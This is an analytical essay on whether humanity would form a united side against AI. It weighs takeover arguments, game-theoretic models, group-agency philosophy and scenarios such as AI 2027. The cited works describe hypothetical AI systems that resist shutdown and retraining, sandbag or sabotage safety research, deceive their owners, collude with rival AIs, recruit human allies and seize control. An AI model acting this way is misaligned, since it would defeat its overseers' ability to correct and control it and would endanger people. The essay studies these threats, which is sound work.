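# Whether humanity counts as one side in a conflict with AI

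## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often describe a possible conflict between "humanity" and "the AIs". They have in mind an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions against the will of most people, and people cannot reverse it. But people live in rival states, work for rival companies and disagree about most things, and some might prefer the AI systems to their neighbours. Describing two sides is harmless as shorthand, but if the case for worrying about takeover depends on each side being united, it matters whether the people and the AI systems really are.

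### The takeover argument

In its simplest form, the argument is that people build many very capable AI systems, those systems have aims that differ from ours, and together they have enough power to win if there is a conflict.

A fuller version appears in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the guide, companies have a financial incentive to build systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that can plan and carry out a month's work is worth far more than one that can manage only ten minutes of it. Developers cannot simply write the right goals into a system, so they train it on data and rewards, and sometimes it learns something they did not intend. In one example, developers trained an AI to win a video game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the coin was somewhere off the shortest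 route, the system kept veering towards it and sometimes lost the race.

Odd goals could bring an AI into conflict with people. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and getting more resources, help with almost any final goal. A system with unwanted goals could also work out that its designers would retrain it or switch it off once they noticed, which would give it a reason to act against them first. On this account, the AI need not hate anybody to see people as an obstacle, since they can stop it.

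80,000 Hours lists several ways AI systems could have enough power to win. A single system might become vastly more intelligent than any person. A company might run hundreds of millions of copies of a system with roughly human abilities, a workforce comparable to a sizeable fraction of the world's working-age population, and every copy would share whatever goals the original had concealed. Or different AI systems might "decide to unite against humanity". How much unity the argument requires depends on the route. A lone superintelligence has nobody to coordinate with, and copies at least start out with the same goal, but different systems from different companies would have to find a common cause and trust one another. The organisation calls the argument for extreme risk strong but not decisive.

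Takeover in this sense involves a contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in work, culture and government, without any coordinated bid for power. On that path there may be no sides.

### How "humanity" enters the argument

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are unusually open about how they get from billions of people to one party. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching AI systems off or retraining them. For AIs, it means any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs look like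 this, with the AIs' payoff first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning holds for the AIs, so both attack and each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

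In the story behind the table, the "humans" are at first the management of one company that owns one AI system. The system's goals do not quite match the company's, so the company wants to replace it, and the law allows that. If the system resists, Salib and Goldstein expect "a broad swath of humans, including government actors" to step in on the company's side. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to treat anyone who might step in as an opponent, "possibly all of humanity". The human player thus expands from the company's management to the whole species because of a prediction about whom everyone else would support.

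They support this in two ways. First, game theorists who study war routinely treat a nation-state as a single player. Second, law gives millions of separate people a common set of expectations, so judges, police and soldiers will by default back the owner. That seems fair for events inside one country. It is less clear how far it applies between countries, because two governments that distrust each other have no police force above them to put them on the same side. The article concedes in a footnote that the model mainly concerns decisions below the national level, "where ordinary law has bite".

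Salib and Goldstein offer a separate defence of treating the AIs as one player, and suggest that doing so may not be a simplification at all. They argue that if the first human-level system exists as millions of copies that have identical goals and can coordinate, one may as well describe the copies as one decision-maker. They add that the first such system might crowd out investment in others. This defence depends on the copies having identical goals and being able to coordinate, and both conditions can be investigated.

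### Factions, sides and mixed coalitions

Other writers focus on rivalry between humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence could end with one country overtaking the other, with a war between them, or with people losing control of AI altogether. Americans and Chinese are thus competing with each other in "a race that all humanity could lose". The members of a group can all lose without having acted together, so the fact that humanity could lose does not show that it is a contestant.

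A faction is a part of humanity with its own aims and means, such as a state, a company, a party or a movement. A side is a set of actors who act together against another set in a given conflict, whatever else divides them. Two companies can sue each other over patents and still be on one side in a fight against a new tax. Similarly, humanity could have factions and still be one side in a conflict with AI. Whether it would be depends on what the factions would do in that conflict.

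People might also end up in different camps, each with AI systems in it. A mixed coalition is an alliance that contains both people and AI systems and opposes another alliance. Salib and Goldstein mention in passing that one could begin when a misaligned AI tries to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. If the competitor accepts, the contest is between a firm with the AI and a firm without it, rather than between people and machines. 80,000 Hours likewise lists recruiting human allies, by persuasion or deception, among the ways AI systems could make themselves independent.

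### Three meanings of "one side"

Someone who says that humanity is one side may mean that all people share an interest, because a takeover would leave nearly everyone worse off. They may mean that people form a collective agent, a group with procedures for forming aims and acting on them as a body, as a company or a state does. Or they may be predicting that people would fight together. Only the prediction makes humanity a side in the sense defined above. It is easy to assume that people who share an interest would fight together for it, because a single person who wants something, such as to get out of a burning house, will usually act on that wish.

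For groups the step is much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an example that the philosopher David Hume published in 1739–40. Two neighbours own a wet meadow in common, and both would gain from draining it. They agree easily, since each knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. If a thousand people own the meadow, every one of them would still gain, but they find it hard to agree on a plan and harder to carry it out, while each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others", so the meadow stays wet. The thousand owners have a shared interest, but they have no body that can decide and no common effort.

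Cooperation can fail even when nobody is stupid or wicked. This happens when what each person gets depends mainly on what others contribute, when each person loses more by contributing than their own contribution brings back to them, and when one person's choice hardly affects what the rest do. Each can then reason that if the others do the work, the benefit will come anyway, and if they do not, one more contribution will not produce it. Volunteering for military service against an external threat is one of the encyclopedia's examples. Halting a dangerous AI project could present the same problem. The company that halts bears the whole loss, while any resulting safety benefits everybody, including the rivals that carried on.

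But the parallel may be too gloomy. When there are few contributors and the good is important enough, contributing can also be in a person's own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a place with no police, where joining a local vigilante group may make a person noticeably safer. If a handful of companies and governments make the decisions that matter for takeover, their situation may be closer to that of Hume's two neighbours than to that of his thousand. If resistance needs billions of people to cooperate, their situation is closer to that of the thousand.

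Deciding together and acting together are also different things. The thousand owners could elect a drainage board that votes to dig, and only forty people might turn up. The owners would then have a collective agent but very little joint effort. In a sudden flood, most of them might run out with shovels even if no board had ever met. So neither the lack of a common government nor the existence of a common institution shows whether people would fight together. The economist Mancur Olson drew the general lesson in 1965 that one cannot predict what a group will do by adding up its members' interests.

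### Coordination capacity

Coordination capacity is a group's ability to turn a shared interest into joint action. It has five parts: how well the group can communicate, agree on an aim, make promises binding, punish defectors and act in time.

People who want the same thing can fail to coordinate simply because they haven't communicated. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. People may also fail because they disagree about which joint plan to adopt, even though they all prefer some plan to none. In Thomas Hobbes's theory of the state, for example, everyone is better off under some ruler than under none, but different rulers suit different people, and the quarrel over the choice can leave them without a ruler. Factions that all dread an AI takeover could similarly fail to agree on who should control AI instead.

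Promises matter because a plan usually requires someone to act first. Within a country, contract law lets a seller ship goods to a stranger without much fear of losing both the goods and the money. Salib and Goldstein think enforceable contracts could bring people and AI systems into peaceful trade for the same reason. But they point out that a contract in which the two parties simply promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Most promises are backed by the threat of punishment, which can also encourage people to contribute. People are reluctant to contribute when they suspect that others are taking advantage of them, so a credible penalty for shirkers reassures the willing as well as deterring the unwilling. However, monitoring and punishing people takes effort and resources that someone has to provide.

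Favorable accounts of human cooperation tend to leave out speed. Even if a group is certain to unite, that doesn't help if uniting takes two years and the conflict lasts a month. In the game described above, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and Salib and Goldstein remark that coordinated changes to the law are slow, costly and unlikely to arise "at the moment of need".

The same five measures apply to AI systems, which may not score well on them. Millions of copies may be able to exchange messages quickly, but their developers may be reading those messages. Identical training may give the copies a common aim, or each may aim only to complete its own task. It is also unclear what would make one AI system's promise binding on another, or how a group of them would punish a copy that reported the rest to its owners. In a conflict, each party's scores matter only relative to its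 opponent's, so a badly organised human population might still hold out against AI systems that are worse organised or have fewer means.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No one has observed a takeover, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own limits. Philosophical analysis can settle whether it makes sense to call humanity an agent, but not what people would do. A close reading of the takeover arguments can establish which premises they need, but not whether those premises are true. A formal model shows only what follows from its assumptions. Salib and Goldstein say that the relations between their payoffs matter and the exact values do not, but they accept that other relations are possible, and under those the players might act differently.

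In historical conflicts, people really were fighting for their lives, but their enemies were other people, and historians remember some cases better than others. Experiments on people can isolate a cause, but the stakes are usually low and the participants are strangers who part afterwards. Experiments on AI systems test particular models in particular set-ups, and developers replace those models within months. Surveys and public statements record what people are willing to say about rule by AI, which may be a poor guide to what they would do under threat or for money. A case report can prove that something happens, but not how often. The record of rivalry and cooperation over AI is the most direct evidence about the factions that actually exist, but many of them still doubt the danger they have been dealing with.

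## Philosophical analysis: can humanity be an agent or have an enemy?

### What makes a group an agent

Salib and Goldstein's game has a player called "humans" who chooses whether to attack. Philosophical work on group agency helps settle whether anything could really make that choice. Much of this work builds on *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the book as holding that something, whether an individual or a group, is an agent if and only if it has beliefs about how things are, has desires or goals, and can act on them.

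These conditions are easy to meet. Even a thermostat meets them in a rudimentary way, as List points out in *Group Responsibility* (2019), because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach it. A company meets them more fully because it has accounts and forecasts, aims at profit, and has staff who carry out its plans.

List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as having aims, and that Cold War theorists likewise treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players with strategies. This is a reply to the objection that only people have aims, and that "the company wants" is a figure of speech. If our best explanations need a group to be an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. By contrast, we learn nothing about the pedestrians on a street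 by supposing that they have a common aim.

Widespread disagreement among people doesn't by itself disqualify humanity from being an agent. List accepts that the members of a group agent can have deep conflicts and power struggles. Britain was still an agent while its politicians fought over Brexit, because it had ways of reaching a decision.

Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent either. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They may well save the child, but the group has no plan for how to make further plans. If the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, we could only guess at what those individuals would have come up with. A church or a company does have such a plan, so it can pursue its goals when circumstances change.

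### Humanity, the state and the United Nations

A state has the decision-making procedures that the people on the beach lack. In *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, Collins gives the example of the United Kingdom. Most of its citizens are disposed to obey its laws, even if some break them. Parliament and the courts draw on people's views but reach decisions by methods that no citizen uses in private life. Members then carry out those decisions. For example, a teacher who rejects evolution may still teach it because the state has put it in the curriculum. Humanity has no comparable assembly or court whose rulings eight billion people are disposed to obey. Collins therefore classes humanity with "the affluent" and carbon emitters as groups that are not agents.

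A worldwide vote would not automatically fix this, because majority voting can produce a set of aims that no agent could act on. Pettit calls the problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three governments vote on whether to halt an AI project. They agree that a halt makes sense if and only if the project is dangerous and they could enforce the halt.

| | Is the project dangerous? | Could we enforce a halt? | Should we halt it? |
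|---|---|---|---|
| **Government A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Government B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Government C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government is consistent, but a majority finds the project dangerous, a majority finds a halt enforceable, and a majority still votes against halting. Pettit proposes that the group check each new vote against the earlier ones and reconsider when they clash. Some member then has to change a vote, or the would-be group may have to dissolve. States and companies have courts, chairs and committees to push members to resolve the clash, and humanity has nothing of the kind.

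The United Nations is the nearest thing to a body for everyone. Collins thinks it is an agent because its member states have agreed to abide by most of its decisions and its decision procedures belong to none of them. Critics doubt this because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and because the UN relies on states to carry out its decisions. The political scientist Frances Harbour examined six humanitarian interventions and found none in which states had based their decisions on the evaluations of organisations like the UN. Collins answers that every collective agent depends on its members, and that even a powerful state cannot be sure of getting the decision it wants.

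That answer defends the UN's claim to be an agent better than it defends the UN's strength. If a company's board had tried six times to advise departments and none had based a major decision on its advice, the board would still exist, but one wouldn't rely on it in an emergency. The UN is also an organisation of states, so even a much stronger UN's actions would not be humanity's. Collins adds that nobody can act on behalf of something that is not an agent. This seems too strong, since trustees look after money for grandchildren who are not yet born. A body could serve humanity's interests in the same way, but some smaller group would have to appoint it because humanity could not.

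### Ability without decision

A group that is not an agent may still be able to do things. If Hannah plays the piano and Jane plays the flute, the two can play a duet, even if they have never met. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins uses this example from the philosopher Barbara Vetter to argue that humanity also has abilities, including the ability to make the Earth uninhabitable. On Collins's definition, a group can produce an outcome if each member can do a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. For example, everyone who can touch their nose could do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This sounds ridiculous only because people have no reason to do it, and they would have one if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. But fifty philosophers picked at random cannot all hit the bull's eye at darts tonight, because their best throws would succeed only by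 luck.

Humanity may be able to stop an AI takeover, if some pattern of human behaviour would reliably stop it, but it doesn't follow that humanity could decide to. Collins argues that even if every person separately resolved to halt climate change, "humanity decided" would explain nothing more than "each person decided", because each person would have had the final say only over their own decision.

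Collins concludes that humanity cannot have obligations. The philosopher Bill Wringe disagrees, and in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* he defends the possibility of obligations that fall on everyone together. In *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, Wringe (2025) argues that it can be enough that people could have formed a suitable collective agent. Collins objects that, in arguments of this type, if forming an agent is something the group does, the group must already be an agent, and if it isn't something the group does, it can hardly be the group's duty. The dispute matters a good deal for blame but less for predicting a conflict, because neither philosopher needs to suppose that humanity is already an agent.

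Negotiation is harder because humanity is not an agent. Pettit observes that a group with an authorised voice can make pledges, and that its partners can hold it to them. An AI system that preferred a deal to a fight could reach an agreement with a company or a government, but nobody could promise on humanity's behalf that the other companies and governments would keep to it.

"The AIs" have to pass the same test, though they might pass it in a different way. Ants and bees form colonies that behave like single agents because each insect has fixed dispositions that fit with the others'. Pettit thinks people cannot form a group agent this way, since they have to go along with it knowingly. Many copies of one AI system might resemble the colony if their dispositions happened to fit together. Systems from rival developers would be more like the pedestrians unless they had some procedure.

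### Schmitt on humanity's lack of an enemy

A group may not need a constitution or an assembly to have an enemy. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that, in his theory, politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. Two groups are enemies if there is a real possibility of war and killing between them. Any difference, such as religion, class or language, can make people enemies if they care about it enough to fight. A people exists, with or without formal institutions, when its members feel enough shared identity to die for the group.

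In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt (2007, a translation of a 1932 text) argues that humanity as a whole cannot fight a war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". An enemy in war is still a human being, so being human cannot be what separates the two sides. A state that says it is fighting for humanity is therefore taking a word that applies to everyone and using it against some people. Schmitt adapts a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat."

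Schmitt thought that a state cheats when it claims to fight for humanity, and that this makes wars worse because the state can then treat its opponents as outlaws from the human race. His example is the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who quoted with approval Francis Bacon's remark that nature itself had outlawed certain peoples, such as Indians who ate human flesh. Schmitt similarly regarded the League of Nations as at most a possible alliance of some states against others. He also asked who would hold the "frightening power" that a worldwide economic and technical organisation implies. One could ask the same about any body that proposed to control advanced AI for the good of all. A government that raced to build superintelligence in humanity's name would also be speaking for only part of humanity.

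AI systems are on this planet, but Schmitt's reasoning depends on what the enemy is, not where it is. Since AI systems are not human, "human" could distinguish one side from the other, and his logical objection would no longer apply. But a threat alone would not create the kind of enmity he describes. People would also have to see the AI systems as the enemy and be willing to risk their lives alongside foreigners they had never met, and some might refuse. Writing about a single country, Schmitt says that a part of the population that declares it has no enemies may in effect be joining the other side.

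The exception also assumes that the enemy contains no people. AI systems have owners and users, and might have human allies. If one government depended on the systems that another wanted to destroy, soldiers would again be shooting at people, and both governments could claim to be defending humanity. Schmitt's suspicion would then apply fully.

His argument doesn't show that people have no common interests. Everyone can have an interest in stopping an epidemic, even though nobody can be at war with a virus in his sense. His examples also establish only that some appeals to humanity are frauds, not that all are. His comparison of a political community with a person acting in self-defence has a weakness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a community can die while all its members live on, so a threat to the community is not the same as a threat to a life. This difference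 matters less if AI systems would kill everyone, because the group and its members would die together. It would still matter if a takeover left people alive but powerless.

### Who is "humankind" in the Anthropocene?

Scholars of climate change have had a similar dispute over whether humankind as a whole is to blame. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has come to shape the whole planet. In 2014, the Swedish human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg objected to the claim that humankind as a species had brought this about. They pointed out that a small number of British owners had introduced steam power, and that the rest of the species had no say in it. Many people still burn hardly any fossil fuel. In their view, blaming humankind hides the people who made the decisions and makes global warming look like a product of human nature, which nobody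 can do much about.

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, one of the writers Malm and Hornborg criticised, had argued that a history of capitalism is not enough to understand the crisis, because climate change threatens the conditions of life for the whole species and the rich have no lifeboats. Malm and Hornborg answered that the rich do have lifeboats, since floods affect wealthy and poor neighbourhoods so differently. Collins's account of group abilities suggests another partial defence of speaking about the species. It may be that only a vast number of people together could make the planet uninhabitable, but this implies nothing about how to divide the blame among them.

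The objection also applies to the sentence "humanity is building a technology that could destroy it". A few companies are building it, with money from investors and permission from governments, and most people have no say. But the question about lifeboats may have a different answer here. Wealth can buy higher ground in a flood, but if an AI company lost control of its systems, its owners might be no safer than anyone else, even if they were responsible for the disaster.

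### Alien values, and how alien other people are

Perhaps people are on the same side in a deeper sense, because they want broadly similar things and AI systems might want something completely foreign. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this idea in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The economist Robin Hanson had complained that people who worry about AI risk treat AI systems as "other" and want too much control over the values that steer the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

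The usual worry is that a very powerful AI system with slightly wrong goals would rearrange the world to suit them, and that a small error in goals can ruin the result when a system pursues them to an extreme. But people's values also differ. Two friends might agree about most things, except that one cares somewhat more about freedom and the other about happiness. If one of them had unlimited power and centuries to refine their ideas, the other might be appalled by the result. Someone who thinks that small differences are fatal in an AI system should then feel some of the same distrust towards other people, at least if those people had as much power. The argument is about degree, and doesn't imply that other people's values are as foreign to us as a machine's. Carlsmith (2024) told a Stanford audience that the series was more of a meditation than the defence of a thesis.

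In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith stresses that human values also include pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards those whose values differ from ours. A person who holds these values can disagree with a foreigner, or perhaps with an AI system, without regarding either as an enemy.

Still, the difference in degree may be very large. All people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and they all feel pain and age. Even a tyrant needs a habitable planet, and so far tyrants have also needed other people to grow food and carry out orders. An AI system might need none of this and might have a use for the land and energy that keep people alive. Shared biology therefore limits how bad a human victory could be for the species. It protects particular people much less, since perpetrators of genocide had the same needs as their victims. And if AI systems did all the work,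 a tyrant would no longer depend on other people's labour.

### What a shared interest in survival is enough for

Nearly everyone therefore has an interest in AI systems not wiping out humanity. Successionists, who would accept AI as humanity's replacement, deny that this interest should be decisive, but most arguments about extinction can take the interest for granted. That interest alone makes extinction a disaster for Americans and Chinese alike, no matter who claims to represent humanity, and gives each government a selfish reason to prevent it.

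As with Hume's meadow, a shared interest in survival is not enough reason to predict that governments would act together. It also doesn't cover every kind of takeover, because AI systems could take control and leave people alive. The question would then be how they treated people and what the alternative was. A political prisoner might not think rule by AI was obviously worse than the present government, and a country about to lose a war might prefer it to rule by the enemy.

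## What takeover arguments assume about each side

Critics sometimes accuse takeover arguments of a double standard because the arguments depict people quarreling and missing their chances while AI systems from rival companies cooperate on a common plan. If writers only assumed this asymmetry, a reader who doubted it could dismiss much of the case. Some well-known texts do assume part of it, but others argue for it, and at least one barely relies on it.

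### Karnofsky's stipulation

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He leaves the question of why they would do this for later and argues that they could win, even if no single system were much cleverer than a skilled person.

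His argument depends mostly on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ computer operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use it to run 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

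Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs would be united. He needs this assumption to answer the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so other people's systems would stop any one that tried to seize power. He thinks the objection is a reasonable reply to many horror stories, but says it fails if the AI systems are willing to coordinate, because then all that matters is how much the AIs have and how much the humans have. When a reader asked why the systems would coordinate, he replied that there was no clear answer, though he thought the chance reasonably high if developers made them all in similar ways.

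Karnofsky claims that an AI attack could succeed against "the combined forces of the entire world", but much of his story depends on some people cooperating with the AIs. People could attack the buildings that house the AIs' computers, so the AIs need a base that nobody can shut down. They might get one by giving human allies valuable inventions and having those allies rent the property, or by making a deal with a government. Once the base had enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky also describes a route that relies on deception alone, in which the AI copies take over their own company's computers while appearing to work hard for it. That could fool people who were united but badly informed.

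He compares the AIs to the population in a revolution, who keep quiet until they see a chance of winning and then quickly start fighting. One reader answered that people could respond to signs of a takeover in the same way, and that they would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war, because nearly everybody would lose. The reader admitted that people's record on global problems is far from perfect.

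### A deal between rivals' AI systems

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In the version that ends badly, human rivalry matters at almost every step. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might help them control it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. Later, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the American president refuses because America is winning.

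The AI systems then use this rivalry. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons. DeepCent's system tells Beijing the same about America, and both countries put AI in charge of their military build-up. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which each country will replace its AI with a new one, Consensus-1. Everyone believes Consensus-1 will care about both nations, but it serves a compromise between the two old systems. In 2030 it kills almost everybody, and by then hardly anyone is resisting.

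The American and Chinese systems have different goals, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors have to explain why the two systems make a deal. Neither system has to trust the other, because cheating becomes more dangerous as Consensus-1 spreads. If the American system broke the agreement when Consensus-1 was running on 30 percent of each country's computers, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own country's computers as well as all of China's.

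The AI systems inside OpenBrain don't all take the same side either. Agent-3, an older system, helps the researchers catch Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the copies had been using their intelligence to do it badly.

*AI 2027* argues that AIs would unite rather than just assuming it. The argument depends on AI systems learning to build a successor with exactly the goals they choose before people learn to do it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that this is impossible today but will be easy once somebody has solved superintelligence alignment. If people solved it first, they could build systems loyal to themselves, and their governments could use the same kind of treaty as the AIs. In the story, people don't learn how in time because Agent-4 does the research and makes its results look too complicated to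 explain. That is plausible if people have handed over the research, but one story can only show that a treaty between AIs is conceivable, and is little evidence of how likely it is.

### When one system is enough

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a single superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current techniques. Their argument doesn't assume that rival AIs would cooperate, and their illustrative story follows one AI, Sable, which escapes from its developer. A sympathetic *Book Review* inserts "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees with the thesis.

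This argument relies on a huge gap in ability rather than an alliance. If one system can outwit everybody put together, it makes little difference whether people face it with one army or two hundred. Human division matters earlier, before superintelligence is built, as the word "anyone" suggests. A hundred cautious governments cannot protect themselves by refusing to build it if one reckless company goes ahead. For Yudkowsky and Soares, human unity therefore matters mainly as a way to prevent the contest. Their argument is most open to challenge on the size of the gap. If the leading system were only slightly ahead of the others, it would matter a great deal whom the others supported.

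### The argument premise by premise

One can assemble most takeover arguments from the same seven premises. The table marks which of them depend on how united each side is.

| Premise | Does it need united AIs? | Does it need divided humans? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build AI systems that can plan, do research and run organisations at least as well as people can. | No | No |
| 2. Some of these systems have goals that they could pursue better if people lost power. | No | No |
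| 3. Developers keep running these systems despite warning signs. | No | No, but rivalry makes it likelier |
| 4. The systems get computers, money or weapons that people cannot easily take back. | No | Yes, if people knowingly help them; no, if they steal or deceive |
| 5. The systems that want power are stronger than everyone who opposes them. | Yes, unless one system is strong enough alone | No, but division weakens the opposition |
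| 6. No comparably strong AI systems protect people. | No, since such protectors might not exist, but an alliance of AIs would also explain it | No |
| 7. People do not stop the systems in time. | No | No, but division costs time |

The takeover argument does not require a divided humanity, because people can also give an AI power out of ignorance. A world government with no enemies could still misjudge a system's goals and put it in charge of the power stations. But such a government would be under less pressure to hurry, and a faction that had lost an election would have no foreign power to ask for computers.

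The assumption that AIs are united is harder to drop. If no system is strong enough to win alone, several must work together, or the others must at least stand aside. Standing aside is a weak requirement, because systems that care only about finishing their own tasks might do nothing to help or prevent a takeover.

The next table sets out what the argument predicts if each side is united or divided.

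| | Humans united | Humans divided |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs united** | Two sides fight. People have their best chance early, while they can still switch the machines off. Later, the side with more resources wins. | AI systems recruit some people, set states against each other and grow stronger under a faction's protection. Takeover is likeliest here. |
| **AIs divided** | People use some AI systems to watch and fight others. A takeover requires one system to be far ahead of the rest. | Alliances of people and AI systems compete. One may win, and its human members may or may not stay in control of it. |

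Karnofsky's headline claim pits united AIs against united humans, as does Salib and Goldstein's two-player game. *AI 2027* begins with division on both sides and ends with a single AI facing people who have stopped resisting. The real situation could change similarly, so it isn't enough to ask how divided AI systems are when first built.

Division among AIs doesn't necessarily make people safer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mainly models one AI and one human side, but it adds that if there were two misaligned systems, one might attack people first to get ahead of the other. A system that could safely wait if it were alone might then act because waiting had become too risky.

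### Reasons to expect united AIs

The simplest reason to treat AI systems as one side is that many of them may be copies. In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work almost as a single mind. But identical goals can make copies competitors, for example if each wants its own project to get the most computing power. *AI 2027* has a partial answer to this. In its scenario, OpenBrain trains whole virtual companies of copies to succeed together. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time, but the group as a whole tries to survive and grow.

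Systems from different companies might also resemble each other because their developers train them in similar ways. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies might not provide real variety, since they would all use similar methods and data. The systems would then be likely to have similar faults, but it is less clear that they would have similar loyalties. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that if powerful AIs pursue their goals to extremes, even a very small difference between two systems' goals could end their cooperation. Carlsmith's example of the two friends, one slightly fonder of freedom and the other of happiness, applies equally to two AI systems.

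AI systems with different goals could still gain from merging. Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, and 50 percent from a merger that serves both equally. People often have similar reasons to avoid war, but they cannot merge into one person, and each may suspect the other of lying. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code or jointly design a successor, as in *AI 2027*, so that neither has to trust the other's promises.

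The same calculation gives AI systems a reason to settle with people, as long as people have a fair chance of winning. If people had only a 2 percent chance, they could not expect an AI to offer them much. Whether a group is included in a settlement therefore depends at least as much on its strength as on its kinship with the other parties.

### Owners, laws and trade

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that the "AI workers of the world" would unite. Most AI systems will have owners, usually companies, that want the systems to work for them. Kulveit expects the owners to use AI to supervise AI, and to be fairly good at it. A company can inspect its own system freely, but has no reason to let a competitor's system do so. The owner is therefore usually better placed to check the system's intentions than another AI system that might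 ally with it.

Karnofsky objected that this seemed to take powerful methods of controlling AI for granted. Kulveit replied that his argument didn't depend on how easy such methods are to find. In his view, practically anything that helps AI systems trust each other would also help people supervise them. Karnofsky's essay had suggested, for example, that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, and Kulveit asked what would stop him from pretending to be an AI and asking about their plans. He thought it often unrealistic to assume that AI systems could easily come to trust each other while people had no way of finding out what those systems wanted.

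The link may be weaker than he suggests. A system can cooperate with an inspection by a partner and resist one by its owner, and inspection is much easier when the system cooperates. But the partner still has to make sure that the system hasn't hidden anything. Kulveit expected power to be spread across AI systems, companies, states and individuals, but he didn't conclude that people would be safe. He said that nobody knows how to make that whole arrangement serve humanity.

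Other critics think that AI systems could live alongside people under shared laws even if their aims differed. Matthew Barnett argues that agents with different values usually do better by trading and compromising than by fighting. Robin Hanson made a similar case in 2009 by comparing the future to a country one might retire to. Retired people have little work to offer, so they care mostly about whether the locals respect their property. Hanson expected AI systems to need law to keep the peace among themselves, and thought people could do well if they were covered by the same law.

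Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has questioned the common remark that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning places too small for human hands. The main reason we don't hire them is that we can't talk to them. AI systems can talk to us, so they could offer us work even if they were far more capable than we are.

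Trade protects people only while they have something to sell, or while seizing their property costs more than it is worth. In the later part of *AI 2027*, a few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy and everyone else lives on handouts. Hanson's argument from law also depends on the AI systems staying separate. If they merged, the resulting system would have no other AI systems to keep the peace with. Even separate systems could have laws that protected them but not people, just as slave-owning societies had courts and contracts for the owners.

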